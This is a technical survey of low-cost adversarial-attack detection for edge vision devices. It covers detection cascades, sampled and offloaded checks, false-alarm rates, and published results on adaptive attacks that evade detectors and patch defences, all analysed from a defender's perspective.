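A cascade runs a cheap check on every input and passes only the doubtful ones to a more expensive check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to an object detector from 2001, which used quick tests to reject most of the candidates before doing any heavy computation. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives a general cost formula, which multiplies the cost of each stage by the share of inputs that reach it. For two stages, it has the same form as the earlier formula for cleaning only suspicious inputs:

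expected cost = c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and p is the share of inputs passed on. A cascade never costs more than running both checks on everything, but it can cost more than running the second check alone. It saves money, time or energy only if p is less than 1 − c₁/c₂.

An attack has to trigger both checks to raise an alarm. If the first check passes 90% of attacks to the second, and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. False-positive rates multiply in the same way if the two checks make mistakes independently.

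Suppose the first check takes 2 ms and the second takes 120 ms, the time Kaul and colleagues report for their detector. Suppose also that the second check flags 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless frames. The times below are averages for harmless traffic.

| Attacks passed on | Harmless frames passed on | Average time | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no first check) | All | 120 ms | 95% | 5% |
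| 99% | 50% | 62 ms | 94% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 14 ms | 85.5% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 1% | 3.2 ms | 66.5% | 0.05% |

The cascade in the third row cuts the average time by 88% and the false-positive rate by 90%, but its false-positive rate could be as high as 5% if the same harmless frames confuse both checks. A frame that reaches the second check also takes 122 ms, longer than it would without the cascade.

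A good first check can be hard to find. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports a test of a lightweight model that looked for pop-up overlays on 2,364 web pages and forwarded suspicious pages to a better model. To catch 95% of the overlays, the lightweight model had to forward 88.6% of the pages. When it forwarded only 36.4%, it missed 40% of the overlays. The paper recommends running the better model on every page unless the system is overloaded.

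In *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge*, Hossen, Mistry and Kamal (2026) built a cascade on a Jetson Nano, a small GPU module. A tiny network screened images of fabric and passed suspicious ones to YOLOv5n, which located the defects. The first stage passed on all 20 defective images, but also 113 of the 229 good ones. False alarms made up 85% of the images that reached YOLOv5n.

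The system processed 13.45 images a second, compared with 9.86 for YOLOv5n alone. The new software decoded one image while the networks processed another, which accounted for 91% of the speed-up. The cascade itself cut the time spent running networks by only 5.1%, because its first stage took 22.67 ms, nearly half of the 47.77 ms that YOLOv5n needed in the simpler system.

Attacks are probably much rarer than the defects in this test, but that would hardly reduce the computation. Even with no defects, the first stage would still send 49% of the images to the next stage. When the inputs a cascade looks for are rare, the computation it needs depends almost entirely on the first stage's false-positive rate.

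*AMDS* (2026) reports better results for a three-stage cascade that detects adversarial network traffic. The first stage settled 76.5% of inputs, and only 9.0% reached the most compute-intensive stage, with no loss of accuracy. However, attacks made up 64% of the inputs in the main test of the full system. The share of inputs reaching each stage could be quite different on a network that carries mostly harmless traffic.

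### Checking one frame in n

A simpler way to save energy is to check only one frame in every n, which lowers the expected detection energy per frame from c to c/n. However, an attack may begin and end between checks.

Suppose an attack lasts k frames and starts at a random point in the schedule. If k is less than n, the chance that no check falls within it is 1 − k/n. Longer attacks face at least one check, but the detector may miss them anyway. If the detector catches an attacked frame with probability r, and k = m × n + j, where m is a whole number and j is less than n, the chance of missing the attack is

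(1 − r)^m × (1 − r × j/n)

An attacker who can time the attack can easily avoid a fixed schedule. If the device instead checks each frame with probability 1/n, timing no longer helps, and the chance of missing the attack is (1 − r/n)^k. The table uses n = 10 and r = 90%.

| Length of attack | Missed, fixed schedule | Missed, random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 91% | 91% |
| 5 frames | 55% | 62% |
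| 10 frames | 10% | 39% |
| 30 frames | 0.1% | 6% |

Random checks do worse against longer attacks because they sometimes leave long gaps. A compromise is to check one randomly chosen frame in each block of ten. An attacker can't predict the exact frame, but any 19 frames in a row include at least one check.

These formulas assume that each check is an independent chance to catch the attack. But an adversarial patch that gets past the detector once will probably do so again in the next frame. In the extreme case, every check of the same attack gives the same result, so the detector misses 10% of attacks however long they last.

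The doorway camera described earlier takes one picture a second. If an intruder is in view for five seconds and the camera checks every tenth picture, half of all intruders pass without being checked. On a car with a camera running at 30 frames a second, the same schedule can delay the first check by 0.3 seconds, and at 50 km/h the car travels 4.2 metres in that time. Checking only some pictures therefore suits attacks that stay in view for a long time, such as a sticker on a road sign opposite a fixed camera.

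### Sending the input to another computer

A nearby server or a cloud data centre can run a detector that is too large for the device. If the device spends e_local on its own processing and sends a share s of its inputs, its expected energy use per input is

e_local + s × e_send

The server uses energy too, but not from the device's battery. Offloading the check saves battery energy only if the device uses less energy to offload it than to run the full check itself.

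Moitra and colleagues measured the energy needed to send an image and to check it on the Raspberry Pi. Sending one CIFAR-100 image over Wi-Fi raised the current by 160 milliamps for 3.5 ms, which uses 2.8 mJ at 5 volts. Their full three-layer check needs 0.78 mJ, so sending even this tiny image takes 3.6 times as much energy as checking it on the device.

With a larger detector, the result can reverse, and sending the image can use less energy than checking it on the device. A CIFAR-100 image is 3,072 bytes and would take about 0.25 ms to send at 100 megabits per second, so most of the 3.5 ms was probably overhead. At that speed, an uncompressed 224 by 224 image would take about 15 ms and 12 mJ to send, including the overhead. That is more than the 7.1 mJ for running a network the size of MCUNet-in3 on an STM32N6, but far less than the roughly 1.6 J estimated earlier for PatchBlock on a Jetson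 Orin Nano.

RobustEdge was designed for devices whose main model already runs in the cloud. In that setup, a detector on the device can save energy by blocking attacked images before the device sends them. At the 0.49 ms average for clean traffic, a check takes about a tenth as much energy as sending an image, so the detector saves energy overall only if it blocks more than about 10% of images.

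Moitra and colleagues report that checking on the device can make the whole system over 166 times as energy-efficient as earlier designs that check in the cloud. The device's total energy use can't have fallen by that factor, because half of the test images were clean and the device still had to send them. Blocking every attack could therefore at most halve the energy used for transmission.

### Checking a model split between device and server

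In split computing, the device runs the first layers of the main model and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. The server can check these activations without adding to the device's workload.

Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, trained a small classifier to label the activations as clean, attacked or corrupted by a hardware fault. The distinction is useful because a faulty device needs a self-test or repair, while an attack means that the system should reject the input.

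They tested it with a ResNet-50 that compresses the activations before sending them. More channels give the classifier more information but also mean more data to send.

| Channels sent | Attacks identified | Clean inputs labelled as attacks | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 15.7% | 26.6% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| 9 | 95.9% | 0.4% | 34.3% |

Esposito and colleagues recommend three channels as the best compromise. Nine channels may be better for a device that rarely faces attacks, since the false-positive rate is a tenth as high, but the device must send three times as much data. The rates are imprecise because each test set contained only about 250 clean inputs, so 0.4% is a single input. A version of the Mahalanobis detector adapted to the same activations increased the number of operations by about 180% and did worse overall.

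The attacker in these tests knew all of the device's half of the model and could query the server's half, but didn't try to fool the classifier. The researchers counted operations instead of measuring delay, but they expect little delay because the server can run the classifier alongside its half of the main model.

Splitting the model also gives attackers another target. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) considers an attacker who intercepts the activations on their way to the server and alters them. A detector on the device can't catch this, because the change happens after the activations leave the device. Standard encrypted connections would reveal the change, so a detector on the server is most useful when the link is unsecured or the attacker controls a relay that decrypts the data.

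Yousefi and Debroy's detector learns to compress and reconstruct clean activations, then flags those that it reconstructs badly or that have an unusual compressed form. Radio interference can also make clean activations look abnormal. In one test, noise raised the false-positive rate of an existing detector of this type from 0.4% to 30.1%. They therefore added measures based on the median reconstruction error, which a few large spikes hardly change.

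This helped, but the result depended heavily on where they split the model. Under severe noise, the AUROC for one strong attack on VGG19 was 1.0 with a split at layer 16 and only 0.555 at layer 20. The check took about 13 ms on a server GPU in both cases. Noise at this level lowered the main model's accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points in a test at layer 20, so good accuracy on the main task doesn't show that the detector still works.

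### When the link fails

If the server's reply is late or missing, the device can run its own smaller detector instead. If that detector takes 8 ms and the latency budget is 20 ms, the device can wait at most 12 ms for the server before starting the local detector. Running the local detector on every input avoids this wait but uses more energy.

*TrustGuard* (Mohamed, Maatouk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for traffic cameras and vehicles that splits its checks between the device, a nearby server and the cloud. The device compares the strength of low, medium and high frequencies in each image with their usual values. If it finds an attack, it can filter the image, reuse earlier valid data or switch to a safe mode, such as cautious traffic-light timings or lower vehicle speeds.

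TrustGuard correctly sorted 92.6% of inputs into clean and attacked when it used all three levels, and 79.8% when it used only the device's check. The lower figure suggests how well the device might do if its link broke, though the researchers didn't test that. They switched off the other levels to measure their contribution.

Their latency and energy figures are less convincing. They report 23 ms and 2.1 J per check on a Raspberry Pi 4, which implies an average power of 91 watts, far more than the Pi can draw. The nearby server needs another 18 ms, so the 23 ms probably covers only the device's part of the work.

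If the link failed at random 1% of the time, average accuracy would fall only from 92.6% to about 92.5%. But jamming the link during an attack would leave the device with only its own check, so a designer should judge an offloaded detector by how well the device performs without it.

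## How many false alarms a device can bear

Any detector sometimes flags a harmless input, and the device or its owner then has to respond. How often this happens depends as much on the number of inputs as on the false-positive rate.

### From a rate per frame to alarms per hour

false alarms per hour = false-positive rate × harmless inputs per hour

A camera at 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% therefore raises 1,080 false alarms an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. Checking only one frame in ten would still produce 108 an hour. The doorway camera described earlier takes one picture a second, so it would produce 36.

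To average one false alarm a day at 30 frames a second, a detector could flag only one harmless frame in 2.6 million. Most test sets are far too small to measure such a rate. If a detector flags none of 8,000 clean images, the number used to test TERMon, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/8,000, or about 0.04%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would raise about 40 false alarms an hour.

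### How few alarms are real

Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that come from attacks:

share real = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of frames attacked, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is attacked, or about one an hour at 30 frames a second, and the detector catches 90% of attacked frames.

| False-positive rate | False alarms an hour | Share of alarms that are real |
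|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,080 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 108 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 47% |

Catching every attack instead of 90% of them would raise the first figure only from 0.09% to 0.10%. At TERMon's rates for PGD attacks, about one alarm in 6,400 would be real.

Attacked frames usually come in groups, so a rate of one attacked frame in 100,000 could mean that a patch is in view for five seconds once every 139 hours. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the camera would raise about 150,000 false alarms between attacks.

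### What a high AUROC can hide

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. It also equals the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Because rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range, a detector that caught no attacks at false-positive rates up to 1% and every attack at higher rates would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

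In TERMon's tests, output entropy had an AUROC of 0.836 but caught only 2.8% of out-of-distribution images at a false-positive rate of 1%. Sateesan and Dushku found that some clean images are hard for the main model, which gives them uncertain, high-entropy answers. A threshold high enough to let most of these images pass also lets most of the out-of-distribution ones pass.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The monitor flags frames in which the main model has missed an object, whether or not there was an attack. Its AUROC was 0.704, but to catch 95% of these frames it also flagged 75.9% of the others. About 15% of the test frames contained a missed object, so only 18% of the alarms were correct, hardly better than the 15% expected from flagging frames at random.

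### Waiting for several flags

A device can reduce false alarms by waiting until the detector has flagged at least k of the last n frames. If the detector flags each frame with probability p, independently of the others, any particular pattern of i flags in n frames has probability pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) such patterns, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames from n. Adding up all the cases with at least k flags gives

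P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

If flags on clean inputs are independent and each occurs with probability p, the probability of a false alarm under a two-of-three rule is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 0.00032 at TERMon's clean flag rate of 1.03%. Under a four-of-six rule, it is 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶, or about 1 in 6 million at the same rate.

These are the probabilities for a single window of n frames. A device that applies the rule after every frame checks overlapping windows, and the same flags can trigger several of them. A new alarm starts only under three conditions: the detector flags the newest frame, it flagged exactly k − 1 of the n − 1 frames before that, and it didn't flag the frame that has just left the window. The probability per frame is

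C(n − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹

| Rule | New false alarms per frame | At 30 frames a second | At one picture a second | Shortest wait at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 1 in 98 | 1,101 an hour | 37 an hour | none |
| Two of three | 1 in 4,800 | 22 an hour | 18 a day | 33 ms |
| Four of six | 1 in 9.2 million | one every 85 hours | one every 106 days | 100 ms |

Stricter rules take longer to detect real problems. TERMon's lowest detection rate for a harmful weight corruption was 66.5% of runs. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that, at this rate, the two-of-three rule raises an alarm within twelve runs at least 99% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the four-of-six rule.

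### Consecutive frames are nearly alike

The table assumes that a flag on one frame doesn't make a flag on the next more likely. Sateesan and Dushku make the same assumption, and they call for tests on clean inputs in the order a device would receive them. Their test images were unrelated photographs. In a video, a harmless poster can trigger the detector frame after frame.

Suppose the detector still flags 1.03% of clean frames, but each flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. False flags then come in about 111 runs an hour, averaging ten frames each. The two-of-three rule raises an alarm for every run of at least two frames, or about 100 an hour. The four-of-six rule needs a run of about four frames. About 73% of runs (0.9³) last that long, so this rule raises about 81 alarms an hour, nearly 7,000 times the rate predicted in the table.

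Errors can persist over many frames. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a phantom object that stayed in a car's tracking output for 39 consecutive frames, or 19 seconds, without any attack. Even if each frame had an independent 50% chance of containing such a phantom, all 39 frames in a given run would contain one only about once in 550 billion tries.

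Yatbaz and colleagues also found that extra frames help little. When the best version of their monitor used four frames, spaced half a second apart, instead of one, its false-alarm rate at 95% detection fell only from 81.8% to 75.9%. Frames 33 ms apart probably help even less.

A developer can test a waiting rule by running it on clean video in the original order and counting the alarms. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rule raises no more than one false alarm in 85 hours, it must run for about 255 hours without a false alarm, in conditions as varied as those the device will face. Spacing the frames further apart makes their errors less alike but delays the alarm. Four flags from frames half a second apart take at least 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres.

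### Attacks that last and attacks that don't

Waiting for several flags works only if the attack lasts long enough to produce them. Corrupted weights stay in use until the device reloads the model, and a printed patch may stay in view for many frames. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) measures a patch's success by the longest run of consecutive frames in which the main model misses the pedestrian wearing it. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on LiDAR, simulates false readings lasting 32 frames, or about 3.2 seconds, based on what existing equipment can sustain.

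For attacks like these, waiting for more frames could in theory make up for a weak detector. If TERMon's flags on PGD attacks were independent from frame to frame, the two-of-three rule would catch 68% of attacks that lasted 30 frames, compared with 16% on a single frame. But if the scene hardly changes, TERMon's output hardly changes either, and the detection rate stays close to 16%.

The two-of-three rule usually misses an attack on a single input. Suppose someone fools a face-recognition lock with one altered image, and the detector is certain to flag it. The rule raises an alarm only if a false flag happens to fall within two frames on either side, a chance of about 4%. To stop the attack, the device has to block the input on the first flag and accept the false-positive rate of acting on single flags. Or the lock can require several images before it opens, which forces the attacker to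 keep the attack going.

The longest acceptable wait depends on how soon the attack causes harm. In *The missing link* (2021), which analyses one car following another, the main model has to miss the car ahead at least 14 times before the interruption in braking becomes dangerous, because the tracking software bridges shorter gaps. A four-of-six rule could raise an alarm before then. In the highway simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025), losing the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to a collision in 27.3% of runs.

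### Checking consistency across frames and sensors

A detector can check whether frames are consistent with each other instead of counting flags. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a person, in which a patterned umbrella draws the drone closer, and tests three existing consistency checks against it. PercepGuard tracks how the person's bounding box moves and changes size over ten frames, and raises an alarm if the changes don't fit a pedestrian. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with one from a separate object detector and checks whether the person's pose changes naturally. This requires three more networks, for detecting objects, estimating the pose and judging how the pose changes. The third check predicts the drone's own motion and looks for deviations. In a simulated flight, it missed the attack at every threshold tested.

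A detector can also check sensor readings against a prediction. *A Security-Aware Edge Artificial Intelligence Framework for Robust Autonomous Decision-Making* (Silva, 2026) describes a system built on a drone with a Jetson Nano. It predicts the drone's position, speed and orientation, and compares these predictions with readings from the camera, motion sensors and satellite navigation. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the predictions and the readings, which accounts for how much they normally differ.

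| Check and attack | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard, umbrella | 60.7% | 0.7% | uses ten frames |
| VOGUES, umbrella | 88.8% | 3.7%; 66.3% with a harmless umbrella in view | not reported |
| Silva's system, altered camera images | 88% | 5.3% | 210 ms |
| Silva's system, false satellite signals | 92% | 4.1% | 180 ms |

The umbrella results are for attackers who did not try to evade these checks. VOGUES also shows why an average false-positive rate can mislead, since on a rainy day an ordinary umbrella could keep the alarm going for most of the flight.

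At its top speed of 5 metres a second, the drone travels about 1 metre in 210 ms, which is within the 1.5 metres it has to keep from obstacles. Silva set the threshold at 99% confidence, which should flag 1% of normal readings if the noise model is right, but the measured false-positive rates are four to five times as high. The paper doesn't say whether these rates are per frame. If they are, 5.3% at 18 frames a second means about 290 false alarms in a five-minute flight, each of which should make the drone hover. Yet the system lengthened normal missions by less than 3%, or under 9 seconds in five minutes. Either the false alarms came in a few long runs or the rate isn't measured per frame.

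Agreement between sensors doesn't prove that an input is genuine. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated an attack that adds the same false object to camera and LiDAR data. The attack succeeded in 85.5% of attempts against a model that combines the two.

### The cost of responding

How many false alarms a device can tolerate depends mainly on what it does after each one. The limits in this table are illustrative and are for a camera running at 30 frames a second.

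| Response | Assumed limit | Tolerable false alarms | Per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the frame and reuse the last result | 1% of frames lost | 1,080 an hour | 1 in 100 |
| Drive slowly for 5 seconds | 1% of driving time | 7 an hour | 1 in 15,000 |
| Call a person, who needs 2 minutes | one operator for 100 cameras | 0.3 an hour | 1 in 360,000 |
| Emergency stop | no more frequent than rear-end collisions by human drivers | one in 140,000 hours | 1 in 15 billion |

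Dropping one frame does little harm, but during a lasting attack the device would drop every frame and have only an increasingly outdated result to use. It would then need another response, such as switching to a different sensor.

The limit for needless emergency stops follows an example in ISO 21448, a safety standard for cars. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the example divides the total distance driven in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If drivers cover 700 billion kilometres and have 100,000 such collisions, the limit is one needless stop per 7 million kilometres, or per 140,000 hours at 50 km/h. This is cautious, since not every needless stop causes a collision. But even if its errors were independent, TERMon's four-of-six rule would exceed the limit by a factor of about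 1,650.

Designers of emergency braking accept more missed hazards in return for very few false alarms, as *Vision Zero* (2019) points out, while a system that brakes gently can react more often. In the simulated crossings of *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), a last-resort braking system that waits for consecutive scans braked needlessly in 1.12% of harmless cases but failed to brake in 24% of avoidable collisions. The 1.12% is a share of whole crossings, so false alarms were much rarer than they would be at 1.12% of frames.

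Even gentle braking can slow a car substantially if a false alarm persists. Kaul and colleagues calculate that the 19-second phantom would slow a car travelling at about 8 metres a second by 7.2 metres a second, without ever triggering hard braking.

In Ganiuly and colleagues' simulations, waiting for three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false stops by 63.7%. Most of the phantoms that had triggered a stop lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so one that lasted 3.2 seconds would probably still trigger a stop. Slowing down whenever LiDAR detections became unstable reduced collisions after the detector lost a car from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs, but lengthened journeys by 6.8%.

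A device can also start with a mild response and move to a stronger one if the problem continues. Silva's drone hovers first and flies home if the anomaly lasts more than two seconds. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to attacks that slow down object tracking by filling it with phantom objects. After one abnormal frame, it limits how many new objects the tracker accepts. After three abnormal frames out of five, it deletes recent or doubtful objects. It also keeps a fixed cap on the tracker's matching work at all times. The defence takes about 1 ms per frame on a Jetson AGX Orin.

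Gu and colleagues measured how false alarms affected tracking on clean video. Without the defence, the tracking score was 57.6. At the default threshold, the defence responded on 5.2% of frames and the score fell to 56.5. At a more sensitive threshold, it responded on 99.8% of frames and the score fell to 17.4, because the stronger response deleted every new object. When the researchers changed the deletion rule to spare new objects, the score at the more sensitive threshold was 57.0.

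The milder rule also gave less protection. Under attack, it let the tracker hold about 51 objects, instead of the original rule's 2. With the original rule, 99% of attacked frames finished within about 49 ms, compared with 191 ms without the defence. But the tracker missed nearly every real object, so a car using that rule would need another way to detect them.

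## Attackers who know the detector is there

Most of the detection rates given so far come from tests in which the attacker targeted only the main model. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to find an input that fools both the detector and the main model. The attacker can also try to make either one miss its deadline by sending inputs that take too long to process.

### Why a small detector may be easy to evade

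The argument against small detectors has four premises:

1. A detector turns each input into a score, so it is a model too, and changes to the input can change its score.
2. An attacker with a copy of both models can search for an input that fools the main model and keeps the detector's score below its threshold.
3. The attacker can run this search in advance on a large computer, while the device has only milliseconds for each check.
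4. A smaller detector measures less about each input, so the attacker has fewer conditions to satisfy.

If all four are true, a low-cost detector may add little security. The attacker looks for an input x′ close to the original x such that

f(x′) ≠ y and s(x′) < t

where f is the main model, y is the correct answer, s is the detector's score and t is its threshold. For a mass-produced camera, getting a copy of both models may take no more than buying the camera and reading out its software.

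The claim that smaller detectors leave the attacker more freedom is the weakest part of the argument. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and TERMon checks eight numbers. For very small changes, keeping all eight constant rules out only eight of the 3,072 independent directions in which the image can change. A detector with a single score rules out only one, however large its network. A larger network may still make a successful attack harder to find if its score changes more erratically. But the detector's size matters less than whether an attack can fool the main model without changing what the detector measures.

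### Ten detectors that failed

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, five gave no extra protection and three gave only a little. The other two helped only on simple datasets.

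One of the ten detectors was a separate neural network trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. It caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacks weren't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then treated the main model and the detector as a single classifier with an extra class for attacks, and their attack succeeded every time. The average change to the image, measured as a Euclidean distance, grew only from 2.05 to 2.31, about 13%. On CIFAR-10, the increase was under 5%.

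Keeping the detector secret wasn't enough to stop an attacker who knew its training method. The attacker could train a substitute on different data, create images that fooled the substitute, and use them against the real detector.

The researchers also found that the most obvious way to set up an adaptive attack often fails, which makes a detector look much more robust than it is. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of security, especially if the attacker barely searched, as in the AdvScan test that only weakened existing perturbations.

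The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) concludes from this work that randomness can force attackers to make larger changes, but that defences working directly on raw pixel values were ineffective. The finding about raw pixels is a reason for caution about input checks, although the ten detectors are now old. The review also reports that a stronger attack broke feature squeezing in 2018.

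### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust to all changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2. Robust detection is therefore closely linked to robust classification, even though a detector only has to notice an attack, not work out the right answer.

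"Detector" here means the main model and its attack detector together. It is robust on an image if it accepts the clean version and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the incoming image. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses its label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

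Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2. The search will find at least one image the detector accepts, because the clean one is within range. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean one. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the classifier's answer is correct.

This classifier is impractical because of the search. If ε is 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, each colour value can move by up to 4 steps in either direction, which gives nine possible values. A CIFAR-10 image has up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, neighbours to search. More efficient search methods can skip most of them, but they aren't guaranteed to find an acceptable one.

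The theorem therefore implies very little about how much computation detection needs. It doesn't rule out a small, fast detector that resists every attack, because the classifier built from it could still be impractically slow. It also doesn't imply that a larger detector would be more robust. Proofs that robust classification needs a lot of computation don't apply to detection.

Proofs about training data do carry over from classifiers to detectors, because the classifier needs no more data than the detector. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. If so, a highly robust detector trained on an ordinary dataset would be as surprising as a highly robust classifier.

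This gives a way to check published claims. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 8/255, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must also be possible. The best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that distance. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

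The result also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 gives a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects an image if any neighbour within ε/2 gets a different label. Checking the neighbours requires a similar search for every input, so this doesn't give edge devices a practical detector either.

For patches, distance can be measured as the number of patches of a given size needed to cover all the changed pixels. If a detector handles any two patches, the theorem implies that a slow classifier exists that handles any one. The theorem implies nothing useful about detectors that handle only one patch, so it is a weaker check on many patch defences.

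### Eleven patch defences compared

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches for 11 main object-detection models and pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs, making 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels. Most of the patches hide people, and a few make a model detect a person who isn't there.

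Nine of the defences are practical methods without guarantees. They find the patch and usually cover it up, but a device could also use them to raise an alarm. The table gives the main models' average precision (AP) at finding people, where 100 is perfect. Without a defence, the mean AP was 92.7 on clean images and 30.7 on images with patches that hide people from the models.

| Defence | What it uses to find a patch | Time per image | AP with patch | AP on clean images | Adaptive attack |
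|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | small segmentation network | 44 ms | 60.9 | 92.7 | easily bypassed |
| Adyolo | object detector with a "patch" class | 62 ms | 63.1 | 92.7 | vulnerable |
| NutNet | network that reconstructs only clean images well | 71 ms | 76.5 | 89.4 | vulnerable |
| Zmask | unusually strong activations in the main model | about 420 ms | 56.7 | 91.0 | held up |
| NAPGuard | object detector trained on patches | about 460 ms | 75.9 | 92.7 | vulnerable |
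| LGS | abrupt changes between pixels | about 830 ms | 71.6 | 86.6 | bypassed |
| Jedi | high entropy | about 3.4 s | 58.9 | 87.9 | held up |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | about 12 s | 56.2 | 86.6 | less affected than NutNet |
| PAD | large segmentation model | about 30 s | 76.1 | 91.4 | held up |

NutNet protects best against ordinary patches and is one of the fastest of the nine defences, but none of them fits into the 33 ms available per frame at 30 frames a second. At 15 frames a second, if the defence and the main model ran one after the other, SAC would leave the model 23 ms and Adyolo only 5 ms. Zheng and colleagues don't say which computer they used. If it was a desktop or server, the defences would probably take longer on a Jetson.

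Some defences also mistake ordinary parts of the scene for patches. When the team filmed printed patches with a phone, several other defences did better than PAD because PAD often mistook people for patches and covered them. *False Positives Matter* (2026) argues that evaluations of patch defences overlook such mistakes, which can make harmless images much less usable.

An attacker may not need to know how a defence works to defeat it. With SAC as the defence, AP was only 4.2 when the attacker used a type of clothing pattern SAC hadn't seen in training. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's more varied patches raised AP to 71.3, although those patches didn't include that type of pattern either. The same retraining raised Adyolo's AP only from 18.3 to 22.4. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni et al., 2026) also reports that existing defences struggle with tiny or irregular patches.

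### Do slower defences resist better?

The three fastest defences were all vulnerable to adaptive attacks, while the three slowest withstood them or were less affected. This might suggest that defending against an informed attacker takes more computation than an edge device can provide.

The defences in between don't fit this pattern. Zmask takes about 420 ms and held up, but NAPGuard takes about 460 ms and LGS about 830 ms, and both failed. The property each defence measures better explains these results. Zmask detects unusually strong activations and Jedi detects high entropy. According to Zheng and colleagues, a patch needs these properties to work well, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. LGS detects abrupt changes between pixels, but a smooth patch can avoid these and still fool the main model.

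DIFFender may resist these attacks better than NutNet because its diffusion model uses random noise, which makes its response to a patch harder to predict. PAD's resistance may partly reflect how the researchers tested it. Attacks normally rely on tracing how each pixel affects the result, but the researchers couldn't do this with PAD. They instead made patches that blended in with their surroundings, as the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* explains. An attacker who found a more direct method might get past PAD.

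Zheng and colleagues tested Zmask, Jedi and DIFFender with the adaptive attacks from those defences' own papers, which is a weakness because designers have little incentive to find the strongest attack on their own work. SAC and NutNet failed even against their designers' attacks. Zmask and Jedi already performed poorly against ordinary patches, so adaptive attacks had less protection to remove.

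The benchmark includes no robust defence that is also fast, though it doesn't show that a robust defence has to be slow. Zmask takes about six times the duration of a frame at 15 frames a second, and for one main model its AP against ordinary patches was as low as 6.4.

The other two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, have mathematical guarantees against any patch attack, including adaptive ones, that meets strict assumptions. ObjectSeeker, for example, assumes limits on the number and size of the patches. In a test with one patch and YOLOv3 as the main model, ObjectSeeker reached an AP of 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet. ObjectSeeker works through possible patch locations, so its computation grows exponentially with the number of patches. On an edge device, it would be practical only if the designer could safely assume a single patch.

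### Inputs that take longer to process

Evasion leaves a device's running time unchanged, but an attacker may be able to do harm just by slowing the device down. This works only if the amount of processing the device does depends on the input.

The clearest example is an object detector such as YOLO, which proposes many candidate boxes and then compares them with each other to remove duplicates. This takes up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 4.5 million for 3,000. An attack that makes the model detect thousands of phantom objects in the background can therefore greatly lengthen this step.

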